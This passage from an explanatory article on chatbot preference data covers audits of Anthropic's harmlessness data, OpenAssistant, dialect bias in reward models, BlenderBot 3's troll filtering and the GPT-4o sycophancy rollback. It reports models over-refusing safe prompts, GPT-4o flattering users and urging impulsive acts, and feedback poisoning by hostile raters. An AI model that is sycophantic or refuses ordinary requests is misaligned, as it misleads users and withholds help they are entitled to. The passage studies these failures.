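These shares depend on the auditors' own sense of harm. Each conversation had a single auditor. When the auditors labelled 400 conversations a second time, the two sets of labels had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one conversation, the chatbot said it would rather Black Lives Matter were less confrontational, which one auditor called harmful and another acceptable. The totals hardly changed, however, with 54 answers labelled acceptable in the first round and 60 in the second.

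In one example, a user who claims to be a detective asks whom to frame for murder and suggests a homeless man. One response proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The other, marked as harmless, asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice, and Yeh and colleagues found the same fault in this dataset.

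A clearer definition of harm would not have stopped raters from preferring harmful answers. Raters for BeaverTails, a later public dataset, checked each answer against 14 defined categories of harm and still judged 45% of the preferred answers harmful. The definitions did at least let developers identify which answers to distrust.

### The case for removing sensitive content

Data meant to teach a model about harm have to include harmful examples. A model learns to refuse a request for help with a robbery from a comparison that includes both the request and a bad answer to it. A cautious developer who deleted every comparison containing something offensive before training would also remove the examples that teach the model to refuse.

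The preferred answer, by contrast, doesn't have to be harmful. A developer could keep only the comparisons in which it is acceptable, but by the auditors' figures, about 5,000 of the harmless part's 42,000 comparisons would remain. Generating better candidate responses would waste far less of the raters' work.

Deleting sensitive words takes less work, since a computer can do it without understanding the text. Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect of deleting the names of groups. They had noticed that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part. A model might learn from this to treat certain groups as a sign of danger.

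They trained three small models on three versions of the data:

- Helpful only: 118,263 comparisons, with no red-teaming.
- Full: all 160,800 comparisons in the training set.
- Filtered: 154,076 comparisons, without any whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms.

The filter removed only about 4% of the full set. The auditors chose GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B because these models were old enough not to have had extensive safety training, so any caution they showed would come from Anthropic's data.

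The main test was XSTest, a collection of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound alarming, such as a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and a program counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
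| GPT-2 | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The models refused almost nothing unless their training included the red-teaming data, which led them to refuse many dangerous requests and a good number of innocent ones. Removing the identity terms made GPT-2 and OPT refuse fewer requests of both kinds, but did not make them much better at telling safe from unsafe. GPT-2 refused unsafe prompts 27.5 percentage points more often than safe ones after training on the full data, and 26 points more often after training on the filtered data. Pythia's gap shrank from 28 points to 22, and OPT's grew by about one point.

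### How the models treated different groups

For a second test, the auditors put each of the 50 identity terms into prompts about discrimination from XSTest. Only the terms varied, so they accounted for any differences between groups. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". After training on the filtered data, refusals of safe prompts fell for almost every group.

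That is a benefit, but training on the filtered data also made GPT-2 more likely to continue toxic text with something toxic. The auditors also gave the models the openings of sentences from the web and had them complete each one 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion for 16% of toxic openings after training on the full data and 24% after training on the filtered data. For harmless openings, the figure fell from 4% to 2%. The other two models showed no significant change.

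Chehbouni and colleagues built the filtered set to test whether the uneven spread of identity terms affected the models' behaviour, and they warn that they did not mean it as an improved version of the dataset. A word list deletes friendly and hostile mentions alike, so the filter removes comparisons that might have taught a model to answer an ordinary question about Islam along with those that taught it to refuse an insult to Muslims.

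The experiment probably exaggerates how much the models learned to refuse for safety reasons. GPT-2 answered the Skynet question by saying it didn't understand, and the program could not reliably tell such confusion from a deliberate refusal. Nearly half of the preferred answers in the harmless part were failures, so the models had many examples of confusion to learn from. The auditors' method also taught the models to copy those answers directly before any comparison took place, a step Anthropic's own training did not include.

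The 92% figure also covers only safe prompts about nonsensical discrimination against real groups. A model that refuses these might still answer an ordinary question about African American history. All three models are very small by current standards, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to today's chatbots. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the confusion and the odd prompts affected every group.

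The audit also addresses the belief that making a chatbot safer must make it less useful. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers citing Anthropic's study and found that half mentioned such a trade-off or "alignment tax", often treating lost usefulness as a consequence of safety. Some of the conflict is unavoidable, since a chatbot can't both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But refusing an innocent question because it names a group doesn't protect anyone. The auditors blame crude objectives and poor data for failures like this, and they recommend treating privacy, crime and prejudice as separate problems that each need their own expertise. Soon after its study, Anthropic began using an AI system that applied written principles to do much of the work of judging harm.

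### OpenAssistant: opening the work to volunteers

If Anthropic had too few raters, an obvious remedy was to let anyone join. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers joined through a public website and produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

Volunteers wrote nearly all of the messages, including the chatbot's side of the conversation, and other volunteers ranked the competing replies. This avoided the weak candidate responses in Anthropic's data, but reinforcement learning on these rankings improved the models less consistently than it had improved InstructGPT. The team suspected that this was because the volunteers had ranked replies written by people rather than by the model.

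The project also excluded much of the harmful content that Anthropic had sought. In its guidelines, it instructed volunteers not to write prompts that the chatbot could only refuse. Such a dataset is safer to publish but presumably less useful for teaching a model to refuse.

Moderation relied on the volunteers, who labelled messages for spam, hate speech, sexual content and personal information, and rated them on scales such as rude to polite and violent to harmless. The website automatically removed messages that several people had flagged as spam. Human moderators reviewed other complaints and could delete a single message or everything a person had written. They looked for troublemakers using a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the complaints and negative votes against them. Meta had also encountered troublemakers with its public chatbot BlenderBot 3.

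Kilcher and colleagues checked the results with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages in five languages. Deleted messages had higher average scores than those that stayed, at 0.65% versus 0.12% for attacks on an identity and 1.39% versus 0.18% for sexually explicit text, so the moderators had evidently removed the worse material. But the averages were low even among deleted messages, so many deletions must have had other causes, such as factual errors, bad grammar or being part of a thread that moderators had already cut. A developer who relied on Detoxify alone would have missed much of what people objected to.

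The team published the labels and a separate file of messages filtered out as spam, so anyone who thinks the moderators were too strict or too lax can filter the messages differently. This is hard to do with Anthropic's unlabelled data.

Open participation produced an unbalanced group. Of the 270 people who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. About half of Anthropic's paid raters were women. The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and the team found them through the project's chat server, so the sample favoured the server's most active members. But a small number of active members contributed a significant share of the data, so they mattered most. English and Spanish dominated the 35 languages, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had promoted the project.

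Disagreement among the volunteers also did not reach the reward model. The project merged several rankings of the same replies into one, using a voting rule called ranked pairs. The rule takes the majority's view on each pair of replies, starting with the largest majority, and skips any result that would contradict those already accepted. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C, which does not record the third volunteer's preference for B over A.

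In a small test of political leanings, a model trained on OpenAssistant's data gave more balanced and varied answers than ChatGPT. The team called this result very preliminary. Even if it holds, it may be due as much to the guidelines as to the volunteers, because the guidelines asked for at least two common viewpoints whenever someone wanted the chatbot's opinion.

### Bias against a dialect

A list of identity terms can't detect bias against the way people write, since text in a dialect need not name any group. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. They compared it with what they call White Mainstream English, usually called standard American English.

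They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and converted the prompts and answers into AAL using fixed rules of grammar and spelling. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at worst, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but preferred the answer that revealed the PIN in AAL. Lower accuracy on a dialect can therefore make a chatbot's answers less safe as well as less helpful.

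All 17 models also gave lower scores to the AAL version of an answer than to the mainstream version. This finding is less secure, because the result changed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people instead of texts converted by rules. Six models then scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference. Speakers of AAL had judged that text converted with the spelling rules kept its meaning but sounded only moderately natural, so the models may have scored it lower because it was awkward. Awkwardness could explain some of the lost accuracy too. The test on human writing was also flawed, because the models scored each text without a prompt, which is not how developers use them.

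The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English when the prompt was in AAL. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to reply in mainstream English no matter how its users wrote.

Mire and colleagues did not trace these results to particular raters. They suggest that some raters may consider AAL obscene or offensive, and earlier research found that tweets in AAL were more likely to be labelled offensive. Pretraining on text with little AAL could have a similar effect. The 17 models were trained on various datasets, so the single Black respondent among Anthropic's select raters can't explain the pattern.

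More Black raters might catch errors like the one with the PIN, where the right answer is clear. It is less clear which dialect a chatbot should reply in, since some AAL speakers may want AAL while others may find it patronising or inauthentic from a machine. Mire and colleagues leave this question open and call for research with AAL speakers.

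## BlenderBot 3: removing hostile users' feedback

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot aimed at people aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*, a news report from that week. Tay became the standard warning for developers who want a chatbot to learn from the public.

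Meta took that risk again with BlenderBot 3, which is the clearest evidence for filtering. On August 5, 2022, the company opened the chatbot to adults in the United States. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down on any reply and give a reason for disliking it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta wanted ratings from the public because paid raters are expensive and may not share ordinary users' interests.

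Within days of BlenderBot 3's release, Fortune's *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the bot repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Hostile ratings can't have caused this, because Meta trained the model in large batches and had not yet used any of the public's feedback. The delay gave its researchers time to decide which feedback to trust. In its blog post *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI said its methods would remove suspicious feedback or give it less weight.

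Xu, Ju and colleagues found in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) that about 30% of participants had held hostile conversations, meaning ones in which a safety program flagged more than 5% of the messages. People who arrived through a small advertising campaign before the launch were much better behaved than those who came after the press coverage.

### SafetyMix: a test with simulated hostile users

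On a live website, nobody knows for certain which users are hostile, so it is hard to tell whether a filter has removed the right ones. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) therefore built a test called SafetyMix, described in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They took messages that paid raters had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each of a set of imaginary users, and corrupted the hostile users' labels. They then trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 of these labelled messages, and tested it on 1,000 messages with correct labels.

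They simulated six kinds of hostile user, which they called trolls:

- Ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls do the same, but with difficult messages, such as insults that contain no swear words.
- Lazy trolls label most messages at random.
- Safe trolls label everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls label everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only difficult, unsafe messages and label them safe.

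A filter can work on single examples, on whole users or on a mixture of the two. An example-level filter removes any label that looks wrong, whoever gave it. A user-level filter also considers the person's other labels, since someone who lies once will probably lie again. The method that did best overall combined the two:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several groups.
2. Set one group aside, train a classifier on the rest and use it to predict the labels in the group set aside. Repeat this for every group, so that each label has a prediction from a classifier that never saw it.
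3. For each user, calculate the percentage of labels that differ from the predictions.
4. Remove everything from users whose percentage exceeds a cutoff.
5. Among the remaining users, remove only the individual labels that differ from the predictions.
6. Train the final classifier on what is left.

For example, with a cutoff of 50%, a user who differs on eight of ten labels would lose all ten, while a user who differs on two would lose only those two.

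A gentler method weights each user by trust. It gives every label a score:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability that the classifier assigns to it, and α sets how much the label itself counts compared with the user's record. Suppose that α is 0.5, the filter removes labels scoring below 0.5, and a user has labeled a message safe, a label to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.4. If trust in the user's other labels averages 0.9, their record raises the score to 0.65 and the label stays. If it averages 0.2, the score is 0.30 and the filter removes the label.

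The table gives the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering. Half of the users were hostile in every row except the first. The error rate gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time by this measure.

| Hostile users | No filter | Perfect removal | Single examples | Whole users | Users, then examples | Weighting by trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
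| None | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary trolls | 31% | 8% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 5% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 6% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 5% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 5% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. "Perfect removal", in which the researchers used their knowledge of who was hostile to remove all the bad data, brought the rate down to 8%. It didn't return to 4% because the classifier then had fewer messages to learn from. The combined method reached 12% without that knowledge, more than four-fifths of the improvement from perfect removal. When every user was helpful, the combined method raised the error rate by only one percentage point. A developer who expects many hostile users therefore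 has good reason to filter, since by this measure filtering does little harm even if the users turn out to be helpful.

The filter achieved this while also removing a lot of good data. Against ordinary trolls, the combined method caught 83% of the hostile examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were hostile. Losing the good labels did little harm because the classifier could learn the same things from the remaining users, which would not be true of labels that only a few people would give.

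Against ordinary trolls, removing whole users worked less well than removing single examples, because even trolls label some messages correctly. No method helped against gaslight trolls: soft bootstrapping, which adjusts labels during training, did no harm, but the other filters made the classifier worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. They consider this kind of attack realistic.

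### The check on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three paid raters judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority decided. The researchers then used an existing safety classifier to look for the bad messages, which worked better when they also considered the user's other messages than when they judged each message alone. Because this test was about finding people who wrote bad messages, it did not show whether the method could find people who gave dishonest ratings.

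Xu and colleagues came closer to testing that a year later. They trained reward models on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the public, with and without a filter that removed all of certain users' clicks. They measured the models' accuracy on messages that three paid raters had all rated the same way.

| Training data | Accuracy on good and bad replies | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
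|---|---|---|
| Public clicks, unfiltered | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Public clicks, filtered by user | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid raters' judgments | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid raters' judgments and filtered public clicks | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Filtering improved accuracy at telling good replies from bad by 1.3 percentage points, far less than the simulations might suggest. About 23,000 judgments from paid raters were more useful than four times as many clicks from the public, filtered or not. Adding the filtered clicks to the paid raters' judgments slightly improved the model's general quality but made it worse at recognising unsafe messages. The comparison favours paid raters because other paid raters supplied the correct answers, so if the public sincerely wanted something different from a chatbot, the test would count that as error.

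One reason for the small gain is that users who are hostile in conversation can still give honest feedback. When these users marked replies as off-topic, paid raters judged 36% of those replies good, compared with 39% in ordinary conversations, so the complaints were about equally reliable. Hostile users' thumbs-up clicks were somewhat less reliable, but Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from hostile conversations was genuine.

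An average can also hide a small, targeted attack. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user's votes can lastingly change the answers everyone else gets from a model trained on such feedback. A filter that stopped one such user would be valuable even if it hardly changed overall accuracy.

Paid raters judged 94.4% of replies from Meta's updated chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. The filter accounts for only part of this improvement, because the training also used paid raters' judgments and existing safety data. For this version, Meta also discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. That rule relies on a program to classify how people write, which is risky for speakers of dialects such as African American Language.

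### Asking several users about the same message

Ju and colleagues' filters compare each user with a classifier trained on everyone's labels. If most users are hostile and give the same false labels, the classifier learns those labels and the honest users look suspicious. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposed a way to avoid this, borrowed from research on marking essays. Several users rate each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis infers the correct label from the pattern of their answers, without using the content of the message.

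In an invented example, Ana and Ben call the same seven messages safe and the other three unsafe, and Carl gives the opposite answer every time. All three people's answers divide the messages into the same two groups. The division would be equally clear with twenty Carls, because consistent liars sort the messages as well as honest people do. The answers alone don't show which group is safe, so Ilagan assumes it is the larger one. This is reasonable if users are rating a decent chatbot's replies, most of which should be safe.

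Real users are less consistent, so the method works with probabilities. It estimates how often each user says "safe" about messages in each group, uses those rates to reassign the messages to groups, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Feedback from someone who is almost always wrong is then useful, because the method in effect reverses their answers.

Ilagan tested this on simulated ratings of 200 messages, each rated by five users from a pool of 50. In the most extreme version, 90% of users were hostile and reversed 95% of their labels, while honest users made mistakes 5% of the time. About 14% of individual ratings would be correct, and a majority vote among five people would be right about 2% of the time. Latent class analysis still recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. When the same proportion of users mostly answered at random instead, the analysis failed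 and sometimes did worse than a majority vote, because random answers contain no pattern to reverse.

The method therefore suits a coordinated attack like the one Microsoft described. However, users must supply about five times as many ratings as Ju and colleagues' approach needs, and some will have to read messages from other people's conversations. Users who give every message the same label, including Ju and colleagues' safe and unsafe trolls, must be removed from the data before the analysis. If most of the messages in a batch are unsafe, the method can reverse every label. Ilagan did not have the computing resources to compare the two approaches directly, so it is unclear which works better against a more typical mix of users.

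### When sincere users look hostile

All these methods assume that each message has one correct label, so anyone who keeps giving a different answer must be careless or malicious. Xu and colleagues state this assumption when explaining why they removed users who often disagreed with the classifier. The assumption fails when people sincerely understand a message differently.

In an invented example, 100 sincere users each label the same 20 messages. Eight messages contain a phrase that 85 users take as an insult. The other 15 users speak a dialect in which it is a friendly greeting, so they label those eight messages safe. All 100 agree on the other 12 messages. The developer removes any user who disagrees with the classifier on more than 30% of messages.

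The classifier learns the majority's view and predicts "unsafe" for all eight messages. Each dialect speaker disagrees with it on 8 of the 20 messages, or 40%, and the filter removes all 15 dialect speakers and nobody else. This deletes 300 of the 2,000 labels, including 180 on which the dialect speakers agreed with everyone else. The share of "safe" labels on the eight messages falls from 15% to zero, and a chatbot trained on the remaining data could learn to treat a greeting as abuse.

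A higher cutoff would not solve the problem. At 50%, the user-level step would keep all 15 users, but the combined method would then delete their labels on the eight disputed messages. Weighting by trust could also delete these labels. Suppose the classifier gives "safe" a 15% chance on the disputed messages and the agreed label a 95% chance on the others. With the settings used earlier, a dialect speaker's label on a disputed message scores about 0.40, so the filter removes it. The filter would delete the dialect speakers' labels only on the messages where they know something the majority doesn't. Latent class analysis would keep all their ratings, but it would still give each message a single label, and the other 85 users would outweigh these 15.

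Research on real ratings suggests that this is a practical problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers, people who answer without real effort. In one dataset, 123 people judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 questions about their experiences of the work. The filters often removed people with unusual opinions and kept the spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer often agrees with others, so a filter based on agreement can easily miss them.

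Spammers made up 15% of the people in the first dataset and 19% in the second, yet the filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5%. When they removed more, the average ratings moved away from those of the sincere raters. In the survey of workers, no filter identified spammers more accurately than assuming that everybody was sincere. These results come from only two datasets and concern lazy raters more than hostile ones, but they are a good reason to filter sparingly when a question has no single right answer. Even a 5% limit would not fully protect the dialect speakers, because with no hostile users to remove, the filter would take its five people from the 15.

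### Telling dissent from sabotage

What users disagree about might distinguish a dialect speaker from a hostile user who lies about 40% of messages, even though the percentage of disagreement can't. The dialect speaker's disagreements all involve one phrase, while an indiscriminate liar's are scattered across subjects. A developer can check this with test questions whose answers are not in doubt, such as whether a death threat is unsafe. Fleisig and colleagues recommend such questions, along with information about how long people spend on each rating and how reliable their past work has been. Developers can also check whether raters contradict themselves, though this too can change whose views remain. None of these checks would catch sincere but misleading clicks, the problem OpenAI later had with GPT-4o.

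It also helps to know who the raters are. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical method that infers a separate correct label for each group of raters. The method assumes that a rater either gives their own group's answer or answers carelessly, and it estimates how often each rater is careless. In the example, it could infer that dialect speakers consider the phrase safe and other users consider it unsafe, and still identify a careless rater in either group. In simulations with two groups, its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used method that assumes one correct answer for everyone.

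NUTMEG needs many more ratings per message when a group is small. It inferred the minority's labels with 92% accuracy from five ratings per message when the minority made up 30% of raters, but needed more than 15 when it made up only 10%. If five users chosen at random from the hundred rated each message in the dialect example, about 44% of the messages would have no rating from a dialect speaker. A developer would have to seek out more dialect speakers or send them the relevant messages. On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of how polite different groups would find a text, but made no significant difference for offensiveness, where people disagreed for reasons that their demographic group didn't explain.

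A patient attacker is harder to detect. Someone who wanted a chatbot to accept a real slur could answer every test question correctly, take time over each rating and call the slur a friendly greeting. Fifteen such people would produce the same ratings as the 15 dialect speakers, and on an anonymous website they could also claim to speak the dialect. More ratings from the same crowd would not distinguish the two groups, so the developer would have to ask people known to speak the dialect what the phrase means.

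## GPT-4o: training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Feedback can mislead a developer even when it comes from sincere users rather than hostile ones. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it had introduced in ChatGPT the previous May, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The update had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their own interests. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of feedback that Meta collected with BlenderBot 3.

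### The update and the rollback

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short statement from the week of the rollback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives much more detail. OpenAI released the update over Thursday and Friday. Staff monitored use of the model over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

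The model flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company said it had not fully recognised how many of them now wanted deeply personal advice.

### How the clicks tipped the balance

OpenAI trains its chatbot on several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour) and whether users like it. The company gives each signal a weight, and training favours answers with a high combined score.

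The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI has not explained how it turned these clicks into scores. Each click rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so the usual method would be to train a model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up. The update also changed how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

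An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. A user plans to resign tomorrow and start a business with an obvious flaw. A candid answer that points out the flaw scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the click signal. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on the click signal. The starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty strength β is 0.02, as for InstructGPT.

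| Change to training | Candid answer's lead in combined score | Share of candid answers after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Nearly 100% |
| Clicks make up 30% of the score | 0.06 | 95% |
| Another change halves the candid answer's lead on the main signal | 0.15 | 99.9% |
| Both | −0.045 | 10% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see a candid chatbot both times. With both changes, nine answers in ten are flattering.

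Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real weights. The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part", without singling one out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* more definitely blames OpenAI for giving more weight to user satisfaction, and so teaching the system to please customers immediately. That may be right, but testing it would require repeating the training without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and comparing the results. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such an experiment.

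### Was the flattery there already?

If the primary signal was limiting sycophancy, the model must already have had some tendency towards it. Researchers have often blamed human preferences for that tendency. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

More recent evidence suggests that much of it comes earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table averages their results across the three models.

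| Behaviour | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Takes the user's side on a matter of opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

On opinions and personal advice, sycophancy increased most during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Three of the four involved the same model, OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions then rose from 82% to 94% in a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify.

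Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than people's preferences. Their study does not test what OpenAI did, because the three models learned from prepared preference datasets rather than from clicks by users reacting to advice about their own lives. Still, the results fit OpenAI's account quite well if users' clicks strengthened a habit GPT-4o already had.

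### What a thumbs-up measures

Filters like Meta's could make a chatbot more sycophantic. If 80 of 100 users approve of a flattering answer, a filter could remove the 20 who mark it down.

The 80 are sincere, but they are reporting how an answer feels when they read it, without having seen a more candid alternative or knowing how the advice will turn out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used an AI system to look for signs that a conversation might give users false beliefs, replace their own moral judgment or lead them to act against their values. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

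In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If they had clicked thumbs-up when the draft appeared, it would still have counted as a success. The researchers usually could not see what users did next, so they measured the potential for harm more than harm itself. They also accept that some people may want to defer to a chatbot.

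OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. An experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026 by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, suggests that may not be enough. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI flattery, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. These participants also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A developer who judges satisfaction by whether users come back could therefore reward flattery too, although one conversation can't show how people would feel after a year.

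### Who clicks

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback comes only from the users who click, though most discussions treat it as representing users in general. In its accounts of the training, OpenAI doesn't say how many users click or how they differ from those who don't.

The approval rate among users who click could differ greatly from the rate among all users. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, which 400 like and 600 dislike. If 5% of those who like it click thumbs up and 1% of those who dislike it click thumbs down, the developer gets 20 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, an approval rate of 77%. If annoyed users click more often and the two percentages are reversed, the approval rate is 12%. The true rate is 40% in both cases, and more clicks of the same kind would not bring the estimate closer to it.

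Some evidence suggests that the users who click are not a random group, but none of it measures the size of the bias. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users who notice flattery stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. These users would leave few thumbs-down clicks on the personal conversations where flattery does the most harm. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not rule out a change in who gave feedback. A developer could measure the bias by asking a random sample of users for their opinions and comparing the answers with the clicks.

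### The decision to launch

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's own expert testers said, after talking to the model, that it "felt" slightly off.

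No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but this work had not become part of the process. Managers gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few people's unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

A large group of users thus missed what a few experts noticed. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had been trained on the same kind of clicks, so the test was partly checking whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn them in a test, whether or not its advice is good. Testing with more users would have given a more precise estimate of their approval, but it would not have revealed a harm that approval doesn't measure.

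The experts judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI describes them as experienced designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly, and the Model Spec discourages sycophancy. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A specific task, such as giving the model bad plans and counting how many it praised, might have produced a finding that was harder to overrule than their unease.

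Hindsight makes it easy to overstate the experts' success. OpenAI has not said how many of them had doubts, or how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had doubts about every one, those doubts would have done little to show which update to stop.

OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
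- The launch process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The new rules give a small number of employees more power to overrule what users appear to want. Overruling users would have been right in April 2025, but this power also makes the employees' blind spots matter more. Volunteer testers may not correct those blind spots, since people who sign up to test a chatbot are as self-selected as people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, so that users who want more warmth can have it without imposing it on everyone else.

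TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still say ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, though a reporter's five tests, too few to settle the matter, gave a different impression.

### Project Lily: paying people to look for flattery

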